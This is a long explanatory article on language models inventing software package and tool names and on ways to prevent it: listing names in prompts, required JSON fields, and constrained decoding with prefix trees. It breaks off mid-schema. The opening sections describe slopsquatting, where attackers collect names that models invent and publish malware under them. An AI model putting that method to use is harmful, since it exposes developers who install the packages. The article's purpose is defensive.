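Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore prompt popular models, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious code under one of them. When a model later recommends that name and a developer installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term Hillah and colleagues credit to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real packages, except that the mistake comes from the model.

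The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly, so repetition matters more to the attacker than the overall rate, and names that several models invent are even more useful. All five 2026 models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. Another 128 names were each invented by exactly four of the models. An attacker could find such names cheaply. Churilov estimates that his whole set of answers cost about $1,160.

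Attackers cannot register some invented names. On npm, a name can begin with a scope, which belongs to one owner. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented `@opentelemetry/auto`, but only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` scope can publish a package there. Scopes protect four of the 16 shared JavaScript names in this way. PyPI also prohibits certain names. Its security team reviewed an earlier version of the shared list and reported that 41 of the Python names on it were still open to registration.

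A harmless trial has shown that people install such packages. According to the security company Aikido, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under an invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Downloads are an imprecise measure of potential victims, but the copied command shows how an invented name can spread to people who never asked a model anything. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) also demonstrates the attack with invented names of skills, which are add-ons for AI assistants.

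### Which invented names people registered

About 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) became real packages within about six months. At least one contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and one of those was openly a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so they could be attacks, precautions by security researchers, or ordinary packages whose developers happened to choose the same name. He also didn't check how often plausible names that models don't invent become packages, so we can't conclude from the 1% that anyone was using the models' output to choose names.

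He accidentally made his list of shared names public in April 2026, which let him test whether publishing invented names attracts registrations. He compared the published names with unpublished ones that exactly four models had invented, matched for length and frequency. In the comparison, none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but the base rate was only about 1%, so registrations could have tripled without the study detecting it.

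Larger campaigns are harder to connect to models. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours, under plausible names that a model might invent. But models may not have produced those names, and typosquatters were choosing plausible names long before language models wrote code. Churilov's study gives stronger evidence of an overlap, because the models it tested recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

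## Giving the model the list in its prompt

A model can't choose from a repository's functions or a company's products if it has never seen their names. Listing means putting the closed vocabulary in the prompt and asking the model to choose from it. For the small repository, the prompt would contain the four function names and an instruction to answer with one of them. Listing doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any model that accepts text.

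The list works by changing the text from which the model predicts. In the earlier example, the model gave `_id` a probability of 0.9 after `get_user_by`. If the prompt contains `get_user_by_email` and no `get_user_by_id`, the probability of `_email` rises and that of `_id` falls, perhaps to 0.01. The probability of `_id` doesn't reach zero, because the instruction is only more text and no software enforces it. At that rate, the model would still write `get_user_by_id` about ten times in 1,000 answers that reach `get_user_by`.

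### The Online-CADCOM experiment

The main evidence on listing comes from *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation*, which later appeared in the journal *AI*. Its authors, Menxhiqi and Marinova, work on Online-CADCOM, a web platform that recommends software to electronics engineers from an inventory of 82 verified tools. They prepared 48 requests, 12 for each of four areas: circuit-board design, circuit-board calculators, power supplies and transformers. They sent each request three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under six combinations of three measures:

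- Database context: 2,000 to 7,000 tokens of records about relevant tools, along with the names of all 82.
- List and instruction: the 82 names, repeated at several points in the prompt, with the order "Do NOT invent, assume, or hallucinate any tool names."
- JSON format: a request to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with required fields such as `toolName` and `toolId`.

Between late January and mid-February 2026, the researchers ran the experiment on an older generation of models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and then on a newer one (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). They made 6,912 calls, including some extra tests of reasoning modes. For each response, they counted the distinct tool names and checked how many were missing from the inventory. The table gives the average share of unlisted names.

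| Measures in the prompt | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| Database context | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| List and instruction | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| JSON format | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Database context, list and instruction | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| All three | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The rates with no measures are less alarming than they look, because a model without the list can't know what the inventory contains. For example, GPT-5.2 without the list recommended Altium Designer, OrCAD and Cadence Allegro, which are real products that Online-CADCOM doesn't include. With all three measures, it answered the same request with KiCad and two calculators from the inventory. The test of listing is how often a model that has the names in its prompt still uses others.

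The database context already included all 82 names, so access to the names can't explain why the list and instruction did better. The explicit order and the repetition probably helped, although the two prompts also differed in length and content. Once the prompt had the list and instruction, the database context added almost nothing for the newer models.

The rates behind these averages varied widely between models. With just the list and instruction, 2.9% of GPT-5.2's names were unlisted, compared with 6.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 15.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparisons between companies are rough because the researchers ran Google's models at a lower temperature, which makes output less random. Newer models weren't consistently better. With all three measures, OpenAI's rate fell from 5.3% to 3.3% between generations, while Anthropic's rose from 11.3% to 13.3% and Google's from 3.8%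 to 5.9%.

The subject of the request also mattered. With all three measures, the newer models averaged 12.7% for circuit-board design and 1.9% for transformers. Menxhiqi and Marinova suggest that small, well-defined areas are easier, but the inventory has fewer tools for circuit-board design (eight) than for transformers (ten). A more likely reason is that the inventory omits several famous circuit-board design products. A model trained on a great deal of text about Altium Designer strongly tends to name it. Qi and colleagues measured similar preferences for familiar tool names.

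### Required fields without a list

Asking for JSON without supplying any names raised the share of unlisted names for all six models. The largest increase was for GPT-5.2, from 60.3% to 85.4%.

Menxhiqi and Marinova attribute this to slot filling, in which the model has to complete `toolName` and `toolId` and, without a list, uses names from its training data. If they are right, allowing empty entries should weaken the effect and adding required fields should strengthen it, but they tested neither prediction. They also never combined the JSON format with the list alone, so it is unclear whether a list would cancel the effect without the database context.

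Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. Their program reads tool names directly from JSON fields, but in ordinary prose it recognizes unlisted names by patterns such as "Designer" or "Studio", and it misses some. In a check of 50 responses, it found 485 names and missed 28, of which 27 were in the 25 prose responses from the condition with no measures. The researchers note that this makes their main result conservative, since the true rate with no measures must be higher than the measured one. But the same error exaggerates the harm from JSON, which they compared with that understated rate. If a prose response contains ten detected names, of which 6.5 on average are unlisted, counting one missed unlisted name would raise the rate from 65% to about 68%. An error of that size could explain some of the ten-point rise in the older models, but probably not GPT-5.2's rise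 of 25 points.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that required fields can cause fabrication, though in a different task. Usman showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and asked how people were reacting. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in JSON fields for the sentiment, the main themes and a representative quote, it invented one in all 40 trials. Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time they had to fill in the fields. The post and the question were the same in both formats, so the difference must come from the format.

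This makes slot filling a more plausible explanation for the Online-CADCOM result but doesn't confirm it. In a second test, Usman used support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 responses, because that field accepted only a few fixed values. It never invented a customer quote, because the quote field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available. `toolName` also accepts any text, so the models in the Online-CADCOM study could have written "none" there. A formal none option would make that choice explicit, though Usman found that many models don't use it.

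Instructions can also fail when the model has to fill in a required field. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In prose, this kind of instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models, although each had only ten trials. Listing the valid items in the prompt depends on the same kind of instruction, so its success in prose may not carry over to output with required fields.

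Menxhiqi and Marinova call the JSON measure in their Online-CADCOM study "enforcement", but they describe it as a request in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used as a reasoning model, returned valid JSON in only 78.5% of its responses with all three measures in place. Even valid JSON could have contained unlisted names, because `toolName` could hold any string. The study therefore doesn't test constrained decoding, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, so neither the 81.8% with JSON alone nor the 7.5% with all three measures is evidence about what constrained decoding can do.

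### What the unlisted names referred to

Menxhiqi and Marinova also looked up the 197 most frequent unlisted names, which accounted for about three-quarters of roughly 20,000 mentions, and found that none was fabricated. Of the mentions they classified, 59.3% were real tools outside the inventory, such as the circuit simulator LTspice. Another 22.6% were near misses for tools in the inventory, and 18.0% were generic labels such as "Practical Tips".

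The study's "hallucination rate" is therefore a rate of unlisted names, and most of the common ones were real. Altium Designer, for example, is a real product and may suit the engineer who receives the recommendation, but Online-CADCOM has no record of it and has not verified it. In the package studies, by contrast, a missing name usually means that there is nothing to install. The 7.5% here and the 4% to 5% for package names measure different failures, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

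The audit can't rule out that the models invented some names. The remaining quarter of the mentions was spread over more than 2,600 less common names. Spracklen and colleagues found that different models mostly invent different package names, so any invented names in the audit are probably rare ones. The first author also did the classification alone, and reclassifying the 14 names he found ambiguous would shift the shares by up to 4.5 percentage points.

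The audit pooled all the conditions, including those where the prompt contained no names, so its percentages don't describe the errors that remain once the prompt lists the names. With all three measures in place, about 7.4% of all tool mentions were unlisted, including the 2.9% that the audit identified as real outside tools. The measures cut mentions of these outside tools by 83%, but cut near misses by only about half. Telling a model to stay within the inventory evidently does more to keep out other products than to make it write the listed names exactly.

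An engineer can recognize a product name that differs slightly from the listed one, but a program that looks up the string may find nothing. The JSON format included a `toolId`, which would be more reliable for a program to use, but the researchers checked only the names, so a response could pair a listed name with a made-up ID and still count as correct. The researchers also didn't assess whether a listed tool suited the request, so none of their rates include valid but unsuitable recommendations.

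### From single names to whole responses

Even when only a small share of names are unlisted, many responses can contain one. With all three measures in place, 49.5% of all responses contained at least one unlisted name. Among the newer models without reasoning, the share ranged from 32.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study's abstract gives a range of 35% to 63%, which excludes both figures.

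The main reason is that each response names many tools. If each name has an independent probability r of being unlisted, the probability that a response with n names contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named an average of 19 tools per response, and 13.3% of those names were unlisted. For these figures, the formula gives 93% as the share of responses with at least one unlisted name, close to the 91.7% that the researchers observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an average of 15.6 tools per response, and 11.3% of those names were unlisted. The formula gives 85% for this model, but the researchers observed 59%, so its unlisted names must have been concentrated in fewer responses.

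Many of these responses contained only near misses or generic labels. Just 17.5% of responses included a real outside tool that the audit had identified. An application that needs one name per answer, such as the code-search assistant, would also have a lower failure rate per response than one that needs a complete workflow. But if an application needs ten names per response, and an unlisted name is acceptable in at most 5% of responses, the error rate must be about 0.5% per name. No model in the study came close.

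### Reasoning modes

In the Online-CADCOM study, turning on the models' reasoning mode didn't reduce the share of unlisted names, though in principle a model could use it to check each name against the list before answering. With all three measures in place, the average share was 6.8% without reasoning and 7.8% with it for the older generation of models, and 7.5% without and 7.8% with it for the newer one.

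The effect of reasoning is clearer in the newer generation, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. In the older generation, some comparisons were between different models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Among the newer models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a statistically significant difference, and it did 1.6 percentage points worse with reasoning on. Reasoning also made the newer models take between 1.3 and 2.3 times as long to respond.

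This result is much milder than that of Yin and colleagues, who found that training small models to reason sharply increased calls to missing tools. Here the researchers switched on an existing reasoning mode instead of training the models to reason, and the prompt contained usable alternatives. The models also reasoned only briefly, for about 500 to 1,700 tokens on average. Longer reasoning, or an explicit instruction to compare each name with the list, might produce a different result. The researchers tested reasoning with none of the three measures and with all three, but not with the list alone.

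### How far the result generalizes

Online-CADCOM is one platform, and the study included no open models. Other tasks have produced much lower rates. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described the required format to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models only in the prompt. Some fields allowed only a few values, such as "person", "place", "organization", "concept" and "other". An unlisted value was the main error in only 8 of 3,997 attempts. All eight were among the 973 first attempts to classify a question and the entities in it, so about 0.8% is a fairer estimate of the rate. That is still far below the rates for engineering tools.

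In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta studied models that call tools over several turns of a conversation. Five Anthropic models made 2,599 calls, none of them to a tool that didn't exist. With 95% confidence, their true rate of such calls is at most 0.115%. In the open Qwen3 family, the rate didn't fall steadily with size. It was 0% for the smallest model, 1.87% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

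With the list in the prompt, Anthropic's models had the highest rates in the Online-CADCOM study, so the task probably matters more than any general inability to follow a list. A call to an unavailable tool accomplishes nothing, whereas an unlisted engineering product can be a sensible recommendation, and the model has read about many such products. The general labels in Verma's lists have few well-known alternatives. Developers should therefore measure the rate on their own list and requests before relying on a figure from another application.

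Even developers who list every name sometimes add other protections. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt contains all valid tool names at every step. Its developers also check each name before running the tool and train the model on examples of recovering from an invalid name. With all these measures and further training, calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the developers don't report how much listing contributed.

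### Lists too long for the prompt

The 82 names in Online-CADCOM take up about 200 tokens. Menxhiqi and Marinova estimate that 1,000 names would need about 2,500 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 names would need about 25,000 tokens, which every model in their study could accept, although they say that a list of that length would exceed the limits of most models. They didn't test whether a model would follow so long a list as well as a short one. PyPI's 857,000 package names would need around two million tokens, so a package assistant has to list a smaller selection, usually one that it retrieves for each request.

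Retrieval adds a source of error because it may leave out the right item. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) retrieved documentation for five endpoints (the operations a web service offers) for each coding request. The right endpoint was among the five 95.2% of the time. In the other cases, a model that used only the listed endpoints could not have answered correctly.

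The documentation reduced invented endpoints and parameters, and on one set of tasks it more than doubled the average share of correct calls. But when the researchers supplied the correct endpoint and asked the models to fill in only the parameters, the documentation made correct calls about 3% less common. The models had started adding optional parameters that the task didn't need, so a call could be wrong even if every parameter in it was on the list.

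## Blocking unlisted names while the model writes

Listing the valid names in the prompt can make an invented one such as `get_user_by_id` unlikely, but the model can still output it. Constrained decoding makes that impossible by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step. The model needs no extra training, because only the program that runs it and selects each token changes. Developers who use a commercial model through an API don't control that program, so they depend on the provider to apply the restriction, for example through enum fields.

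### The prefix tree and the mask

*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes a loop that works with any language model. The program finds which tokens the constraint allows next, blocks the rest, and draws one of the allowed tokens. It then updates its position in the constraint and repeats.

When the constraint is a list of names, that position is a place in a prefix tree, which groups the names by their shared beginnings. If the model writes the small repository's four function names in pieces such as `get`, `_user` and `_by`, the tree contains the following:

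| Text so far | Allowed next tokens | Can the name end here? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `get`, `list` | no |
| `get` | `_user`, `_order` | no |
| `get_user` | `_by` | yes |
| `get_user_by` | `_email` | no |
| `get_user_by_email` | none | yes |
| `get_order` | none | yes |
| `list` | `_orders` | no |
| `list_orders` | none | yes |

The last column is necessary because `get_user` is both a complete name and the beginning of a longer one. Without a rule about endings, the model could stop at `get_user_by`, which is not a function even though each of its tokens was allowed. The model ends a name with another token, such as a closing quotation mark or a space, and the program allows that token only where a listed name ends.

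To block tokens, the program uses a mask, which marks every token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. The model produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The program changes the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before this conversion, so their probabilities become exactly zero. The allowed tokens keep their relative sizes but now add up to 1, which is called renormalisation. If p(v) is the model's original probability for an allowed token v, and P is the total original probability of all allowed tokens, the new probability is

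p′(v) = p(v) / P

Suppose the model has written `get`. It gives `_user` a probability of 0.9 and `_order` 0.1. After `get_user`, it gives `_by` 0.8 and the end of the name 0.2. After `get_user_by`, it gives `_id` 0.95 and `_email` 0.05. The table shows the probability of each full name, assuming the model always stops after `get_order`, `_id` or `_email`.

| Name | Without the mask | With the mask |
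|---|---|---|
| `get_user_by_id` | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 | 0 |
| `get_user_by_email` | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 |
| `get_user` | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| `get_order` | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mask changes the probabilities at only one step. After `get_user_by`, the tree allows only `_email`, so the probability of `_email` rises from 0.05 to 1. The model can no longer write the invented name, but all of that name's probability has moved to `get_user_by_email`, a valid name that is wrong for a developer who has a numeric ID.

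### Matching tokens to characters

Real models don't always split a name in the same places. Their vocabularies contain many overlapping fragments, so a model could write `get_user` as `get` and `_user`, as `get_` and `user`, or one letter at a time. A token can also extend past the end of a name, as `user(` does. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), this mismatch between tokens and names causes most of the complexity in programs that restrict a model to a formal grammar.

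A program could accept only one standard way of splitting each name, but this can change which answer scores highest. Koo and colleagues give an example in which a model can call either `foo(123)` or `bar(456)`. The model gives `foo(123)` a score of 0.4 when some tokens cross the boundary between the name and the bracket, and 0.2 when the tokens fit the boundaries. For `bar(456)`, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3. If the program allows every split, `foo(123)` has the best single score and the higher total, but if it allows only tokens that fit the boundaries, `bar(456)` scores higher, by 0.3 to 0.2.

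The usual solution is to check the characters in each token. The program builds an automaton, a set of states connected by transitions, that reads one character at a time and accepts exactly the listed names. A prefix tree of characters is a simple example. The program allows a token if the automaton can read all its characters from the current state. After `get_user`, it would allow `_`, `_b`, `_by` and `_by_em` if the model's vocabulary contains them, but reject `_by_id` at the letter `i`.

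Koo and colleagues do this work in advance by combining the character automaton with a second one that maps each token to its characters. The combined automaton reads tokens directly and accepts every possible split of a valid name into tokens. *PackMonitor*, a system that restricts package names, instead stores the vocabulary in its own prefix tree and follows both structures together. If `_by_i` fails, *PackMonitor* can then skip every token that starts with `_by_i`.

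The same idea extends from lists to whole programming languages. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) define a token v as valid after a text x if some further text y makes xvy a permitted output. Testing every token at every step is slow because vocabularies are large (about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3). By preparing the masks in advance, Li and colleagues computed them up to 700 times faster than existing methods for programming languages. A short list of names is much easier to enforce. Koo and colleagues' system prepares a simple constraint, such as a multiple-choice list, in hundreds of microseconds and applies it in a few microseconds per token.

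### What the guarantee depends on

Constrained decoding guarantees that every identifier in the restricted position is on the list, provided that four premises hold:

1. The list is finite and known.
2. The program recognises where each identifier starts and ends.
3. The program masks every token in between according to the list.
4. Generation continues until the identifier is complete.

Before the model writes anything, the empty text is the beginning of every listed name. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that keep the text the beginning of some listed name, and it lets the model stop only when the text is a complete listed name. The finished text must therefore be on the list. Koo and colleagues prove this for any pattern that an automaton can describe, which includes every finite list.

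The guarantee is as strong for a weak model as for a strong one, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's quality. Koo and colleagues tested two models on a task with a required output format. Without constrained decoding, Gemma 2B followed the format in 9% of its answers and Gemma 7B in 65%. With it, both followed the format every time.

A list of valid names can be outdated or include malicious packages. *PackMonitor* used 706,618 names from PyPI, which has since grown to about 857,000. A system that still used the old list would block roughly 150,000 real packages. An up-to-date list would still include any malicious packages that attackers have registered. To exclude them, a company could use its own list of approved packages, which *PackMonitor* supports.

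Recognising where a name starts is easy if the application asks only for a name, but much harder if the name appears within a longer answer. *PackMonitor* reads the answer as the model writes it, separates code blocks from prose, and looks for lines in the code that start with `pip install`. It restricts every package name from there to the end of the line but leaves the rest of the answer unrestricted, so the model can still invent a package in an import statement or recommend an invented one in a sentence. The developers also exclude requirements files, Dockerfiles and the configuration files of automated builds. Even for install commands, their published grammar doesn't allow version numbers or options such as `--upgrade`, so a practical version would need a more detailed grammar.

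Some programs take shortcuts to save time, so they don't mask every token correctly. Li and colleagues describe a system, SynCode, that lets some invalid tokens through because it examines only the first two grammatical units in each token. *FlashTrie* (Anandakumar, Mukkara and colleagues, 2026) includes a speed comparison involving a filter that checks only whether a token occurs at the same position in any listed name. In the small repository, such a filter would accept `get_orders`, because `get` is a valid first token and `_orders` is a valid second token, although no listed name combines them.

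Speculative decoding can cause a similar failure. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens, and a larger model checks them and replaces any it rejects. Koo and colleagues warn that masking only the small model isn't enough, because the larger one could replace a draft token with a forbidden one.

Generation can also stop partway through a name. If the application limits the length of the answer, the model may run out of tokens after `get_user_by`. The program can detect this by checking whether a listed name ends at that point, and reject the output if none does. If the output is only a name, the program can also reserve enough tokens in advance. Each token adds at least one character, so `get_user_by_email`, with 17 characters, needs at most 17 tokens plus one to end the name. This assumes the vocabulary can spell every listed name. Koo and colleagues give the example of a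 vocabulary with digits but no letters, which could not produce most hexadecimal numbers.

### Results for package names

*PackMonitor* tested the mask on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. The main benchmark was HFuzzer, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, writes programming tasks designed to expose invented packages. Each test ran for 1,000 rounds. The mask was compared with retrieval of information about real packages and with self-correction, in which the model checks its answer and can rewrite it. The table gives the share of recommended packages that were invented.

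| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-correction | Retrieval and self-correction | *PackMonitor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% | 0% |

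Retrieval helped most models only slightly and made Qwen2.5-Coder marginally worse. CodeLlama's fall to 1.30% is less impressive because it recommended only 231 packages with both remedies, down from 1,004. A remedy can lower the rate by making a model recommend fewer packages, so the developers also counted the packages each model recommended with the mask. Four models recommended 2% to 11% fewer than before, and CodeLlama recommended about 50% more.

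The zeros mainly confirm that the program works as designed, since the mask prevents any other result for names after `pip install`. The developers didn't measure whether the packages suited the tasks. The model may have replaced some of the blocked names with real but unsuitable packages, as happened with `get_user_by_id` in the example.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples without invented packages. The developers compared *PackMonitor* with fine-tuning on a second benchmark, Package4U, because the fine-tuned models often failed to produce the answer format that HFuzzer requires. Both the fine-tuned models and the requests in Package4U came from the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues. On this benchmark, fine-tuning reduced the rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama, while *PackMonitor* again reduced both to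 zero. The other remedies were weaker in the 2024 study, where retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate to 12.24% and self-correction lowered CodeLlama's to 25.51%.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard test of writing Python functions, DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 72.6% to 45.7% and CodeLlama's from 18.3% to 4.3%. *PackMonitor* left the scores of all five models unchanged, as expected, because a model has little reason to write an install command in this test and the mask should rarely switch on.

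On HFuzzer, the mask increased the average time per answer by 7% to 28%. Qwen2.5-Coder took 0.86 seconds instead of 0.80, and Llama 3 took 1.15 instead of 0.90. CodeLlama had the largest absolute increase, 0.58 seconds, although the worst case in the paper's text is about 0.2 seconds. CodeLlama's extra recommendations may explain part of the delay. Retrieval added 10% to 70%, self-correction added 5% to 94%, and combining the two added 32% to 165%.

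These times depend on building the automaton in advance. Building it takes about 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names, but loading a saved copy takes 0.08 seconds. When the program rebuilt the automaton for every request, answers took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long as without the mask. For 3 million names, building takes 21 seconds and loading takes 0.25 seconds. The developers didn't test a list as long as npm's, which has 4.2 million names.

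### Search engines that generate identifiers

Some search systems have a model write the identifier of the right document instead of comparing the query with each document. If the model invents an identifier, the search returns a result that matches no document. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) trained an early system of this kind, GENRE, to answer with the titles of Wikipedia articles (*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*). GENRE restricts its output to about 6 million titles stored in a prefix tree, which takes up about 600 MB.

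GENRE returns a ranked list of titles, so it uses beam search to consider several at once. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial titles, for example ten. At each step it extends them with every allowed token and keeps the ten most probable results. The time this takes depends on the number of partial titles and their length, but not on the number of articles.

The restriction kept GENRE's output valid and also made it more accurate. De Cao and colleagues tested GENRE on six collections of texts, where it had to identify the article each name referred to. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. The average score was 79.6 out of 100 without any restriction, 85.1 when GENRE could choose from all Wikipedia titles, and 88.8 when the tree contained only a short list of candidates for each name.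 Many of the model's errors were apparently close enough to a real title for the tree to correct them.

GENRE can also add links to a text, switching the restriction on and off much as *PackMonitor* does. Given the sentence "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", it must copy the original words but can mark "Leonardo" as a name. It then writes a link target, and the program restricts it to Wikipedia titles only during that step.

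Renormalisation matters more in beam search than when a model writes a single answer. In a single answer, all the allowed tokens follow the same text, so rescaling doesn't change their order. Beam search compares continuations of different texts, so rescaling can change their order. In the small repository, `get_user_by_email` scores 0.72 with renormalisation and ranks first. Without renormalisation, it scores 0.036 and ranks below `get_user`, which scores 0.18. De Cao and colleagues found that GENRE worked better without renormalisation.

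The difference can also be negligible. In *ZeroGR*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in a film recommendation system and found that 99.9% of the recommended items were the same. They explain that a trained recommendation model already gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens in the early steps, so renormalisation hardly changes the scores. In the repository example, by contrast, 95% of the probability at one step goes to a forbidden token.

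### Product and video recommendations

Recommendation systems increasingly use the same method. They give each product or video a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes in which similar items share the first few codes. Most possible sequences don't belong to any item. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) describes TIGER, a system whose IDs have four codes with 256 possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations, but only 0.1% to 1.6% of its top ten recommendations were invalid without any restriction. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) reports no invalid IDs among the advertisements its system generated on four datasets, also without a prefix tree.

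A model that has learned a whole catalogue evidently seldom invents an item, so the restriction is more useful when the application needs only part of the catalogue. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube model that chooses from between 100 million and 1 billion videos. One feature needed only recent videos, so the list contained about 20 million from the previous seven days. Older videos were real but unlisted, and with the restriction every recommendation came from the list. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1% in a live experiment, but it added the restricted model as an extra source of recommendations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

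A valid semantic ID may belong to more than one item. *SIDScope* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined several published sets of IDs. In one set, for 12,101 beauty products, 20.5% of the products shared their complete ID with at least one other. When items share an ID, the application needs another rule to choose between them, because the prefix tree guarantees only that the ID exists.

### Speed with very large lists

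Language models run on accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips are fast at processing large blocks of adjacent data but slow at following links from one part of memory to another, which searching an ordinary prefix tree requires. If the tree is in the computer's main memory instead, the accelerator has to stop at every step and wait for the mask.

Su and colleagues solved this by rearranging the tree. Their system, STATIC, numbers every position in the tree and stores each position's allowed next tokens side by side in one long array, along with the numbers of the positions they lead to. To build the mask, the accelerator reads a fixed-size block from the array and ignores entries that belong to other positions. For the first two codes of an ID, where many more combinations are valid, it uses a complete lookup table. The researchers measured how much time different methods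 added to each step for the list of 20 million videos.

| Method | Added time per step | Enforces the list exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree in main memory | 31.3 ms | yes |
| Binary search on the accelerator, all tokens | 34.1 ms | yes |
| Binary search, 50 most probable tokens only | 1.56 ms | no, it can miss valid items |
| Hashed list | 12.3 ms | no, 2.1% false positives |
| STATIC | 0.033 ms | yes |

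STATIC adds 0.25% to the model's own running time, while the tree in main memory more than triples the total time. As the list grows from 100,000 items to 100 million, STATIC's time rises only from 0.023 ms to 0.039 ms. It uses at most about 1.5 GB of the accelerator's memory for 20 million items.

FlashTrie, which researchers at Microsoft and Nvidia developed for search advertising, handles 800 million keywords on one GPU. Anandakumar and colleagues report that searching the tree takes 0.56 to 1.91 ms per request on average, depending on how many partial keywords the search keeps. These times cover all eight steps of a request, so they aren't directly comparable with those for STATIC. An optimised CPU version took 9 to 46 ms. In a live test, the time saved let the search engine keep 600 partial keywords instead of 200, and revenue from English-language queries rose by 0.71%.

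Most systems score every token and then discard the invalid ones. ZeroGR checks the list first and, when few tokens are valid, scores only those. Yang and colleagues found that in an industrial search system, 14.29% of tokens were valid at the second step and only 0.05% at the fifth, so most of the usual scoring is wasted. ZeroGR completed the filtering, scoring and selection up to 9.9 times faster than existing systems.

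Keeping a very large list current can be harder than searching it. FlashTrie takes 13.4 minutes to build its tree of 800 million keywords. STATIC builds its array in advance, and Su and colleagues leave real-time updates to future work. Yang and colleagues rebuilt their index 278 times faster than an existing system did, while the old index continued to serve requests. Updates are not a problem for a typical code repository. PackMonitor needs about 0.02 seconds to build an automaton for 7,000 names, so a code-search assistant could rebuild its list for every question and never recommend a deleted function.

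### Listed items that the search misses

A prefix tree keeps unlisted items out, but beam search can still discard the right item early and never return to it. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, prove that when only a few items are relevant, beam search can find the best one every time and still miss many of the others. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) tracked correct items that were plausible recommendations before TIGER began to narrow its search, and found that only 29.9% were still available after the last semantic code.

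New items are especially easy to miss, and a model may almost never output one even after it is added to a long list. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that a model tends to favour the branches of the tree that it saw in training, and that the restriction amplifies an early mistake because few alternatives remain afterwards. The restriction did help with new items in a test by Su and colleagues, but their list contained only new products, so familiar ones could not compete. They removed the newest 2% of beauty products from the training data and asked the model to recommend them. Its first recommendation was never right without a restriction and was right 4.29% of the time with one.

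## Schema fields, short labels and checks after generation

Developers who use a model through an API can still enforce a list by putting it in an output schema, having the model answer with short labels, or looking up each name after the model writes it.

### Enum fields and strict function calling

An enum field is a field in an output schema whose value must be one of the listed strings. For the small repository, the developer would send this schema with each question:

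```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "function_name": {
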